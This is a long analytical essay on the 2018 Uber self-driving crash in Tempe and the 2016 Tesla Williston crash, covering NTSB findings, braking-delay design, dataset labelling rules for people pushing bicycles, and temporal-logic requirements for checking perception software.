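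The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the same section of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not.

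The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Her phone began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't have made her start watching, though her earlier trips may have. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed to her 73 completed runs of the route.

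Uber had made this kind of lapse easier. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber's cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash.

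The company's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

Only one of the NTSB's 19 findings on Tempe mentions the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. In that finding, the agency faulted Uber, which it said "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of such limitations.

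### One second without braking

Uber's software had detected an emergency by 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay called action suppression. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take harder braking than Uber's limits allowed (a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³). During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

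If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within the same limits would avoid the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say whether needless braking had caused any of them. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking might make technical sense in a system still under development, but objected to combining this with a design in which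 the car did not brake for a collision it could no longer avoid.

The delay was especially costly because the braking a car needs rises quickly as it gets closer. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

The car's recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph). To stop in time, it needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s². One second later it was about 3.5 metres away, travelling at 18.1 m/s, and needed about 46 m/s². The Volvo could manage about 9.8 m/s² in ideal conditions. This suggests that the rule allowing hard braking after the delay could seldom have helped with a real obstacle. If avoiding a collision already required harder braking than Uber allowed, it would require even harder braking a second later, unless the obstacle had moved out of the way.

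The table estimates what would have happened if the car had started to brake at 1.2 seconds instead. The estimates leave out any delay in the brakes. The last row uses the average deceleration of 0.92 g that police measured for this car at the site.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| None for one second, as happened | Impact at 39 mph |
| Uber's original limits | Impact at about 30 mph |
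| Uber's later limits (7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³) | Impact at about 22 mph |
| Full braking at once | Stops about 5 feet short |

Removing the delay would not have been enough, because the original limits allowed too little braking to stop a car that had recognised the danger so late. Slowing down would also have given Herzberg more time. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only 2.1 feet farther to cross safely in front of the car. At her walking pace, that would have taken less than 0.4 seconds. Under Uber's later limits, the car would have arrived about 0.3 seconds later, so she might almost have got clear.

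### Safeguards that did not depend on Uber's label

Uber had switched off the car's second braking system, Volvo's City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's software because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

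After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Without any action by the driver, City Safety avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path.

In this simulation, City Safety began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. A car could therefore recognise the danger almost as late as Uber's did and still avoid killing the pedestrian, as long as it then braked hard. City Safety also warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulation, and such a warning might have made Uber's operator look up sooner.

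Volvo's results are weaker evidence about perception because the company assumed that its sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. That meant assuming City Safety would recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night, which Uber's software failed to do. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

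A track test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, addresses recognition more directly. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB's account doesn't give the number of runs or the impact speeds, so the test shows that City Safety could respond to this shape, but not how reliably it would do so.

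An attentive driver could probably have stopped too. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the bend before the crash site, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The car was 243 feet away when it came out of the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time.

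This estimate is cautious. The agency seems to have taken the time left before impact and subtracted the roughly two seconds that a full stop takes. But a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. At 0.92 g, stopping from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, which the car would otherwise have covered in 1.1 seconds. Subtracting 1.1 seconds instead gives the driver about 2.8 seconds after the bend to start braking.

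Visibility was also better than the video from the car suggests. In the video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. When police repeated the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer knew where to look and was moving slowly, so a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her later than that. The police calculated that the operator could have stopped more than 40 feet short if she had been watching the road, according to Stilgoe (2020), in *Who's Driving Innovation?*

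But a driver may be the wrong comparison. Stilgoe points out that the operator, though behind the wheel, was there to watch a computer drive. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as the automation gets better. So the agency named as the probable cause a person's failure at a task it said people do badly. The two findings are consistent, because streaming a television show goes well beyond a normal lapse of attention. But Uber could not have relied on even an operator who followed the rules to perform like an attentive driver.

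### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018. By then it had changed most of the things the NTSB criticised. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression in stages, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to soften a collision the car could not avoid. City Safety now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. To allow this, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands took priority.

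Uber also went back to two people per car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. It expected to take four or five years to put a full safety management system in place.

Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed action suppression, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software can wait longer before deciding that a hazard is real. The result therefore does not show that Uber could have safely removed the delay at the speeds it had used in Tempe.

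In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A deceleration of about 2.5 m/s² would then have stopped the car, so the situation would never have become an emergency under Uber's definition. The new braking rules and City Safety would not have been needed. On this evidence, better perception and path prediction would have been enough to prevent the crash.

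The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail. It had also changed several things at once, so nobody can credit the result to any one change.

Volvo's simulation suggests that a backup alone could have prevented the crash, and Uber's suggests that better perception alone could have. If both are roughly right, either change would probably have saved Herzberg, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two gaps was the real cause.

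### Misclassification as an expected error

The NTSB gave a general reason for concentrating on backups. It wrote that developing an automated driving system "is an iterative process that is expected to contain errors and failures", and that identifying objects is hard for any such system. A company that tests on public roads should therefore assume that its software will sometimes misclassify people, and add enough independent safeguards that no single error kills anyone. On this view, the exact reason for the misclassification matters less than the safeguards available to catch it. Uber had switched off City Safety, suppressed its own emergency braking and removed the second operator. That left one person, and someone who looks down 34% of the time will be watching for at most two-thirds of hazards that arise at random moments.

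The argument also applies to Williston. The NTSB recommended that all vehicles, including heavy trucks, broadcast their position, speed and heading to other vehicles, and thought this might have changed the outcome. A car that receives such a message does not have to recognise the side of a trailer. The agency cited a simulation study in which such systems prevented 19% to 35% of straight crossing crashes at intersections when both vehicles had them.

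Redundancy is good engineering advice, and it doesn't require anyone to specify what a pedestrian looks like. But developers still have to decide what the backup should detect. City Safety also had to detect a person with a bicycle, and Volvo's developers had to settle somehow what it would recognise. A backup is useful only if it doesn't share the main system's blind spots. The Tesla had two sensors, for example, but the crossing trailer was an unfamiliar case for both. To know whether two systems have different blind spots, engineers need some account of what each should detect.

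Perception may also be less prominent in the NTSB's conclusions on Tempe because investigators could check whether the company had a safety plan or reviewed its videos, but had no agreed standard for how well its software should have recognised Herzberg. NHTSA's voluntary guidance listed "object and event detection and response" among 12 safety areas that developers should address, but contained no test for it. The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to develop. It recommended instead that developers submit safety plans and that NHTSA evaluate them, including the developers' measures for keeping operators attentive.

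### Organisations and responsibility

Some researchers look for underlying causes beyond the software and the operator. Macrae analysed 48 official, corporate and press reports on the Tempe crash and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. His account includes details beyond the probable cause. Operators and other staff could not halt testing over a safety concern. Uber had disbanded a team of specialist operators who tested the cars in difficult situations. According to press reports, some operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible.

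Macrae also notes that Uber did not require new software to pass a defined set of track tests or meet formal safety requirements before it went on public roads. The organisational explanation and the specification explanation overlap here, because a company that does not require software to meet written criteria has little reason to write them. Macrae's five groups help to explain why an organisation fails to catch errors of any kind, but they are too broad to explain why the software labelled Herzberg a vehicle and then a bicycle. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) applies the same groups to AI in healthcare.

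In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) ask how responsibility for the Tempe crash was distributed. They break it down into statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", distinguish four kinds of responsibility (task, causal, legal and moral), and mark where each task fell short. Uber's software, for example, was responsible for warning of a collision, and its late warning made it a cause of the crash. The operator who relied on that warning could be morally or legally responsible, but software can't be.

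Ryan and colleagues argue that shortfalls in risk assessment and in the software increased the burden on the operator. They warn that the human nearest to an automated system can become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for outputs that other people were responsible for. The legal outcome partly fits this description. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, so no court ruled on its liability. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she had broken a clear rule against using her phone, so some of the blame was her own.

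Their paper also lists informal requirements and incomplete verification criteria among the reasons why responsibility is hard to trace in systems that use machine learning. If nobody wrote down what the classifier had to recognise, it is hard to say who was responsible when it did not recognise Herzberg.

### How far the idea of an unwritten specification stretches

A defender of the specification explanation could reply that these rival accounts are versions of it. Action suppression worked only if the operator was watching the road. Going from two operators to one was safe only if one person could do both jobs and stay alert. Stilgoe, writing about machine learning and the 2016 Tesla crash, argues that assumptions about social needs, solvable problems and economic opportunities shape so-called self-driving cars. If this reply is right, both crashes came from assumptions that nobody had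 written down and checked, and perception was only one of the areas where those assumptions caused harm.

The NTSB wrote that Uber relied on an attentive operator to notice hazards and intervene in time. In Zave and Jackson's formula, this assumption belongs in D, and it was false at Tempe.

But the reply stretches the term too far. An implicit specification comes from training data, a class list or test cases, and action suppression came from none of them. It was an explicit rule with a duration and numerical limits, and the software followed it, like the sorting routine that meets a bad specification. Uber had also written down the operator's duties. Its procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and its policy banned phones. She violated this written specification. The belief that people can keep this up for hours was unwritten,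 but it did not come from a dataset or class list.

If every mistaken belief behind a design counted as an implicit specification, almost any accident could be blamed on one, and no evidence could count against that explanation. Under the narrower meaning, implicit specifications account for less of the Tempe crash. They help explain why the software kept reclassifying Herzberg and never predicted that she would cross. The delay in braking, the missing second operator and the unwatched videos need the explanations that the NTSB and Macrae give.

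At Williston, one part of the human side comes close to the narrower meaning. Tesla's manual called for "a fully attentive driver", but the car could not measure attention. It measured force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB called a poor substitute because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In practice, this check set the standard for attention, much as the three rear-end tests set the standard for automatic braking. The driver met that standard for 37 minutes, although his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

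## How do driving datasets label a person pushing a bicycle, or an object they have no name for?

Most public driving datasets label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, but at least one labels that person as a bicyclist. The datasets also differ in how they treat the bicycle. Objects that fit no class usually go into a leftover category, which benchmark designers often exclude from scoring and sometimes from training.

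These datasets are public, and none is Uber's. The NTSB listed the four classes in Uber's software but did not report how the company's annotators, the people who label recordings, were meant to tell them apart. The public datasets show what labelling rules look like and how they can affect a car's behaviour. KITTI (2012) and Cityscapes (2016) predate the Tempe crash, and most of the others came after it.

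### Pedestrian, bicyclist or two objects

The *dataset overview* for Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 cities, lists 30 classes, including separate ones for persons, riders and bicycles. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) define a person as someone who would "primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary". Their examples include people pushing a bicycle or standing next to one with both legs on the same side. Annotators therefore label someone pushing a bicycle as a person, and the bicycle separately.

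The self-driving company Waymo uses fewer classes. Its *Perception* page lists four for the boxes that annotators draw in lidar data: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Waymo's labelling rules, which *CorrMem* (2026) reprints, require annotators to label a person pushing a bike as a pedestrian and leave the bike out of the box. The bike gets no box of its own, because Waymo has no box class for a bicycle without a rider. Waymo's finer labels, which classify individual lidar points or pixels, do include bicycles.

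*Argoverse* (2019) has 15 classes and defines a bicyclist as someone "actively riding a bicycle" and a pedestrian as anyone not driving or riding in or on a vehicle. *nuScenes* (2020) has 23 classes but none for cyclists, and its annotators mark whether each bicycle or motorcycle has a rider. According to *Step 4* of a tutorial by the software vendor Voxel51, KITTI's eight classes include pedestrians and cyclists but not bicycles.

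*SemanticKITTI* (2019) adds a class to every lidar point in KITTI's recordings. Unlike Cityscapes, it labels people standing within arm's reach of a bicycle as bicyclists. Its developers noted that a single lidar scan has too few points to separate a rider from the vehicle, which may explain the rule.

A newer dataset, *MicroVision* (2026), labels a person pushing a bicycle as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. But its only class for a bicycle without a rider is "stationary bicycle", so a bicycle being pushed across the road presumably gets that label too.

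| Dataset | Person pushing a bicycle | The bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Class names leave it open | No class |
| Cityscapes | Person | Bicycle |
| *SemanticKITTI* | Bicyclist, if within arm's reach | Bicycle or part of the bicyclist, depending on the reading |
| *Argoverse* | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
| *nuScenes* | Pedestrian, by implication | Bicycle without a rider |
| Waymo, boxes | Pedestrian | No box |
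| *MicroVision* | Pedestrian | Stationary bicycle, by implication |

Each of these rules can be reasonable for the data it covers and still cause errors when other software relies on the label. Uber's software predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. If Uber had trained its classifier under SemanticKITTI's rule, the software could have labelled Elaine Herzberg correctly under that rule and still predicted the wrong path.

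The datasets also label other road users differently. Waymo's annotators label someone on a kick scooter or skateboard as a pedestrian, while Cityscapes annotators label that person, and anyone in a wheelchair, as a rider. A developer who combines datasets to get more examples of unusual road users has to reconcile the labeling rules first, or the model will learn from contradictory labels.

### How many examples there are

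Published class counts don't show how many people in a dataset are pushing a bicycle, because that combination is not a class. The *data card nuScenes* has the nearest figures, with 7,331 labels for cycles with a rider and 17,345 for cycles without one. Most of the riderless ones are probably parked. The counts overstate the variety of cycles because annotators labelled each scene twice a second, so a bicycle in view for ten seconds adds about 20 labels.

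Even ordinary cyclists are scarce in some datasets. *On the safety of vulnerable road users by cyclist orientation detection* (2020) reports that KITTI has fewer than 2,000 labelled cyclists. The researchers built their own set of 12,075 instead. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that cyclists are often a small share of the labels in sets such as Cityscapes and BDD100K, a large American collection of driving videos. The survey also reports that the LLVIP dataset has no class for cyclists and counts them as pedestrians.

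Conditions can also make a combination rare. Cityscapes contains only daytime images in good or medium weather, so it has no images of anyone pushing a bicycle at night. Waymo cuts off the data from its main lidar at 75 metres, but Uber's lidar first detected Herzberg at about 99 metres.

Developers can look for rare cases deliberately. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025) describes how the nuScenes team chose 93,000 images for a companion dataset, nuImages. The team selected about three-quarters of them because an existing detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes such as bicycles and on conditions such as rain, snow and night. The rest were a random sample. Selecting by uncertainty should find many unusual cases, but it can miss those in which the detector is confidently wrong, such as when it is sure that a woman pushing a bicycle is a cyclist.

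### How a label affects the car

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks the class with the highest probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives a person pushing a bicycle these probabilities:

- bicyclist 0.43
- pedestrian 0.41
- other 0.12
- vehicle 0.04

The label is "bicyclist", but moving just over 0.01 of probability from bicyclist to pedestrian would change it to "pedestrian". Yet the software puts the probability that a human is there at 0.84, the sum of the two human classes. A planner that receives only the winning label doesn't get this information. Passing on all the probabilities would be safer, as would assigning a broad class such as "person" first and choosing the specific class later.

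Averages can hide a failure on a rare combination. Take a test set of 100,000 people, again with invented numbers:

| Group | People | Share labelled correctly | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 90,000 | 98% | 88,200 |
| Riding a bicycle | 9,900 | 96% | 9,504 |
| Pushing a bicycle | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 97.7% | 97,714 |

The detector scores 97.7% even though it gets nine in ten of the people pushing bicycles wrong. Correcting all of those errors would raise the score by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a team trying to improve the average has little reason to start with them.

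Many benchmarks reduce this problem by scoring each class separately and averaging the results. For each class, Cityscapes divides the area where the model's mask and the correct mask overlap by the total area the two cover. An early model that Cordts and colleagues tested scored 97.4% on roads, 77.1% on persons and 51.4% on riders. The mean over 19 classes was 65.3%, with riders counting as much as roads. Newer models do much better, but a person pushing a bicycle is a small part of the class "person", so averaging by class still gives that case no extra weight.

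A score that treats each frame separately also hides changes over time. Suppose two detectors each label 90% of frames correctly for ten people, each in view for 20 frames. One detector labels nine people correctly throughout and the tenth wrongly throughout. The other makes its errors at random, so it switches between right and wrong labels about 3.4 times per person (19 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Real errors tend to cluster, so there would usually be fewer switches. Both detectors get the same score, but software that discards an object's past positions whenever its class changes, as Uber's did, would repeatedly lose the evidence of where people were going if it used the second one.

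In nuScenes, human annotators give each tracked object one class for the whole scene. Fong and colleagues report that the team checked this by hand. A detector that processes one frame at a time does not automatically learn the same consistency, so its developers have to test for it or add it with tracking software.

*Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (Kohli and Chadha, 2018) tested four detection methods on the dash-cam video of the Tempe crash, which shows Herzberg with her bicycle. By the paper's count, her whole outline became visible at frame 73 and the impact came at frame 95, at 24 frames per second. Two neural networks, YOLO and RetinaNet, detected a person at frame 74, about 0.9 seconds before impact. A third, SSD, detected one at frame 90, about 0.2 seconds before impact. An older method without a neural network detected a person at frame 75 but also reported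 many people who weren't there.

Two general-purpose detectors evidently found the person despite the bicycle. This is some evidence against the idea that a person pushing a bicycle was too unusual for the technology of the time. However, finding a person is easier than deciding whether that person is a pedestrian or a bicyclist. Kohli and Chadha reported only the first detection, so we don't know how stable the label was afterwards. They also did not test lidar, which Uber's software mostly relied on at Tempe.

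### When annotators disagree

A written rule still leaves difficult cases. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. This settles how to label a person pushing a bicycle if the feet are visible, but in many images a wheel or a parked car hides them. The rule also makes a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down a pedestrian, whereas MicroVision's annotators label that person a cyclist. The paper argues that no finite set of rules can cover every case, and that annotators start to forget rules when the instructions get too long.

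They measure ambiguity by how much annotators disagree when asked whether an object is a human being:

α = 1 − γ × 2 × |yes / (yes + no) − ½|

Here γ is the share of annotators who gave a definite answer. If everyone agrees, α is 0, and if the answers split evenly, α is 1. Suppose six of ten annotators answer yes, two answer no and two cannot tell. Then γ is 0.8, the share of yes among the definite answers is 0.75, and α is 0.6.

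Schwirten and colleagues then tested the effect of removing ambiguous examples from the training data. They used *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which contains final labels but no record of disagreement, so they had a model estimate how annotators would have answered. When they removed examples with α of 0.65 or more, a pedestrian detector produced fewer false positives and scored better overall, except on heavily hidden people. But it also missed slightly more people, especially partly hidden ones.

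Removing the ambiguous examples would save money and improve the average, but it may be a poor choice for a car because it would make the dataset less useful for a case like Tempe. Those examples disproportionately showed partly hidden people, and a bicycle often hides part of the person pushing it. Schwirten and colleagues themselves advise developers to inspect what they are about to remove and to check that the remaining data is still representative.

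Annotators also break clear rules. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) shows two moments from the same Waymo scene, one where the labels follow a rule about including small items that pedestrians carry and one where they violate it. A model trained on both learns a mixture of the written rule and the annotators' habits. A written labelling rule therefore only partly replaces an implicit specification, because the model still learns from the labels.

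Fong and colleagues extended nuScenes by labelling individual lidar points. They used the boxes around objects to assign each point to an object, and where two boxes overlapped, they labelled the shared points as noise. They report that this affected less than 0.8% of points in every class, which is negligible for most purposes, but the boxes around a person and the bicycle she is pushing are likely to overlap.

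The company that trains the model may leave the labelling rules to a contractor. Scale, which labelled nuScenes, says its work for the car supplier Aptiv included "deciding on the taxonomy and developing instructions for labelers". The nuScenes team published those instructions.

### What a car should do about "other"

No class list covers everything on a road, so developers need a category for the rest. Cityscapes has a group called void, which includes a class for movable things such as luggage, animals and rubbish bins. The benchmark does not score void objects, and Cordts and colleagues also ignored them when training their own models, so those models could label a dog as road without any penalty in training or scoring.

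An object can also end up in this category because it is rare. For its detection benchmark, the *nuScenes* team merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which reduced 23 classes to 10. The dropped classes include animals, debris, strollers and wheelchairs. This is sensible for a research competition, because scores based on a few examples are unreliable, but it is dangerous for a carmaker to copy the shorter list, because its tests would then have no class for a person in a wheelchair.

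The step is also easy to take without much thought. DHBW Stuttgart's *Cityscapes labels*, a copy of the file that defines the classes, gives each class one number for the labelled images and a second that replaces it in training. A developer can change how the model treats a class by editing the second number, without changing any image labels.

Under Waymo's rules, an annotator who cannot tell from the camera image whether an object is a pedestrian does not label it as one. Standard training methods treat unlabeled areas as background, so unless developers mark these uncertain cases separately, the model learns that nothing of interest was there.

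In a moving car, the software has to do something about an object with no class, and there are three main choices:

- **Ignore it.** This suits a drifting plastic bag and avoids needless braking, but the car may hit something solid.
- **Treat it as static.** This suits a rubbish bin or a fallen box. The car responds only if the object is already in its path, as Uber's software did when it labelled Herzberg "other".
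- **Avoid it and track its motion.** This suits a person the software has failed to recognise. It needs reliable tracking, and it causes more braking for harmless things.

How the car treats an unclassified object is a safety requirement, because it determines whether the car brakes. The class name does not settle this, and even a more specific name can mislead. Cityscapes, for example, calls luggage "dynamic" because it might be somewhere else in a minute or a day, whether or not it is moving now. If an unclassified object is measurably moving towards the car's lane, tracking and avoiding it seems clearly best.

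### Finding objects without a class

Researchers have tried to make perception less dependent on class lists. The Lost and Found benchmark (2016) tests whether software can find small obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) uses objects outside the Cityscapes classes, and CODA (2022) collects unusual objects from existing driving datasets. All three benchmarks test whether the software can detect an object or recognize it as unfamiliar. They can't cover every unfamiliar object either, so a good score is evidence of general ability but doesn't guarantee success in a particular case.

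Occupancy prediction software divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each is filled, so it doesn't need to recognise separate objects. This suits a case like Williston, because the grid would show filled cubes at the height of the car's roof even though the road under the trailer was clear. Data still influences the method, because developers often build the training examples from labelled lidar recordings. At Tempe, the software would also have had to estimate how the filled cubes were moving.

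Vision-language models, which process images and text together, let developers describe a class in words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Developers could also give these open-vocabulary systems the labelling rules themselves. Vats and colleagues tested this on Waymo's pedestrian rules, one of which is to leave out a pushed bike. Because Waymo's own labels were inconsistent, they prepared 101 examples by hand that strictly followed the rules. They then gave several models a single word, a condensed version of the rules or the full text.

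The table shows how well the models' masks overlapped with the correct ones, in percent.

| System | One word | Condensed rules | Full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 43.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 |
| LISA-13B | 66.7 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| GroundedSAM | 75.0 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 69.0 |
| Vats and colleagues | – | – | 80.6 |

Three of the models did much worse when given the actual specification. Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose model, did about as well with the long text as with the single word. Vats and colleagues improved on Gemini's result by having one copy of the model mark the pedestrians while others checked its work against the relevant rules and sent it back for correction.

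This is encouraging for efforts to make perception follow written requirements, but the test was small and covered only one class. On average, the best system still missed about 15% of what it should have marked. Each round of correction takes three calls to a large model, so the method is better suited to labelling recordings in advance than to use in a moving car. *CorrMem* continued this work in 2026 by reusing past corrections, and again used Waymo's rules as a test.

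### Requirements for the data

In ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO asks developers to set safety requirements for their datasets and check the data against them. The document describes a process for all kinds of AI components, so each developer still has to write down whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

Shared definitions can help with the wording. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Bicyclist* (2025), a glossary entry for automated driving, defines a bicyclist as "the person who rides a bicycle". *Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar dataset, defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot". By these definitions, Herzberg was a pedestrian rather than a bicyclist. OpenLABEL, a labelling format from the car-industry standards organisation ASAM, lets a file record who made an annotation and link each class to its definition. An engineer could then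 trace a doubtful label to the rule behind it.

To cover the Tempe case, a data requirement would have needed both a definition and a statement of how many people pushing bicycles the recordings must include, at what distances and in what light. For example, it could require night crossings recorded from 100 metres down to 10, with the same label in every frame, and a separate test score for that group. A reviewer could check each condition before a car went on the road.

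Checking also depends on records that developers often don't have. Fong and colleagues write that companies usually outsource labelling to contractors that do not reveal how they check quality. For nuScenes, the contractor Scale put the labels through several rounds of checks that it did not document. The nuScenes team then added its own checks, including videos of every scene, which revealed several missing labels.

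## Could a written requirement have exposed the failures beforehand?

A written requirement probably could have exposed the Tempe failure beforehand. If Uber had required its software to keep a record of where an object had been even after changing the object's label, the software would have failed on any test drive where a label changed. Nobody would have had to define "pedestrian" to write that requirement. At Williston, a requirement about large objects in the car's path would have exposed the failure only if testers had checked it against real vehicles rather than the software's own list of objects. Engineers already knew that automatic braking missed crossing vehicles, so a written requirement would mainly have forced a decision about that limitation.

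### Rules that leave "pedestrian" undefined

Partial specifications, which allow more than one output for some inputs, are much easier to write for perception than complete ones. One example is the rule that a cyclist does not turn into a car. An engineer can check software against that rule without knowing what a cyclist looks like in pixels. The rule excludes some sequences of labels, though it does not determine which label is right.

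Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true now and in every later frame of a recording, and ◇p means that p is true now or in at least one later frame. The formula □(detected → ◇classified) means that whenever the software detects an object, it classifies the object in that frame or a later one. A program called a monitor can check whether a recording satisfies the formula.

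Older temporal logics suit a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure, but the number of objects on a street changes from frame to frame. In 2018 researchers in Arizona and California introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which can refer to "every object in this frame" and compare an object's attributes at different times. Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, give this example:

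□( x. ∀id@x, (C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □( y. (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) )

In the formula, C is an object's class, P is the software's confidence in that class, and x and y are frame numbers. The formula means that whenever the software is more than 70% confident that an object is a cyclist, it must still classify that object as a cyclist, with more than 60% confidence, in each of the next five frames.

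The group tested the formula on SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects, using a KITTI recording in which the car follows a cyclist. SqueezeDet failed because it labeled the cyclist a pedestrian in frames 84 and 85. The group then wrote a looser formula that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's last position. They explain that this version suits a car whose motion prediction can handle the change of label. Uber's could not, because it discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's class changed. Engineers therefore need to know how the rest of the software uses the labels before they can decide which ones are compatible.

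In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues applied TQTL to SqueezeDet and another detector, YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, the detectors most often broke the rules by missing an object or misclassifying it. One detector labelled a cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. The tests needed no human labels, since the rules only compare a detector's output in one frame with its output in others.

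### Adding space to time

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extend TQTL to cover positions and shapes. They call the result Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). Their paper opens with the Tempe crash and proposes a requirement in response: the software must assign a class to each new object within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears. The formula for keeping the class is:

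□ ∀Id₁@x. ( C(Id₁) > 0 → □ ∀Id₃. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₃ = Id₁) → C(Id₁) = C(Id₃) ) )

F is the number of the current frame, and class 0 means the object has no class yet. The formula means that once an object has a class, it keeps that class in every later frame in which it appears.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked SqueezeDet's output for six KITTI frames, covering 0.2 seconds. The output broke the requirement by labelling an object a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the third. In three of the six frames, it contains a pedestrian box entirely inside a cyclist box, so the detector probably gave one person both labels. They suggest requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five if the original requirement is too strict for a given system.

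STPL's spatial part deals with the boxes that software draws around objects. In this condition, σ(Id) is an object's box and ⊓ means the overlap of two boxes:

Area(σ(Id₁) ⊓ σ(Id₂)) / Area(σ(Id₂)) ≥ 0.1

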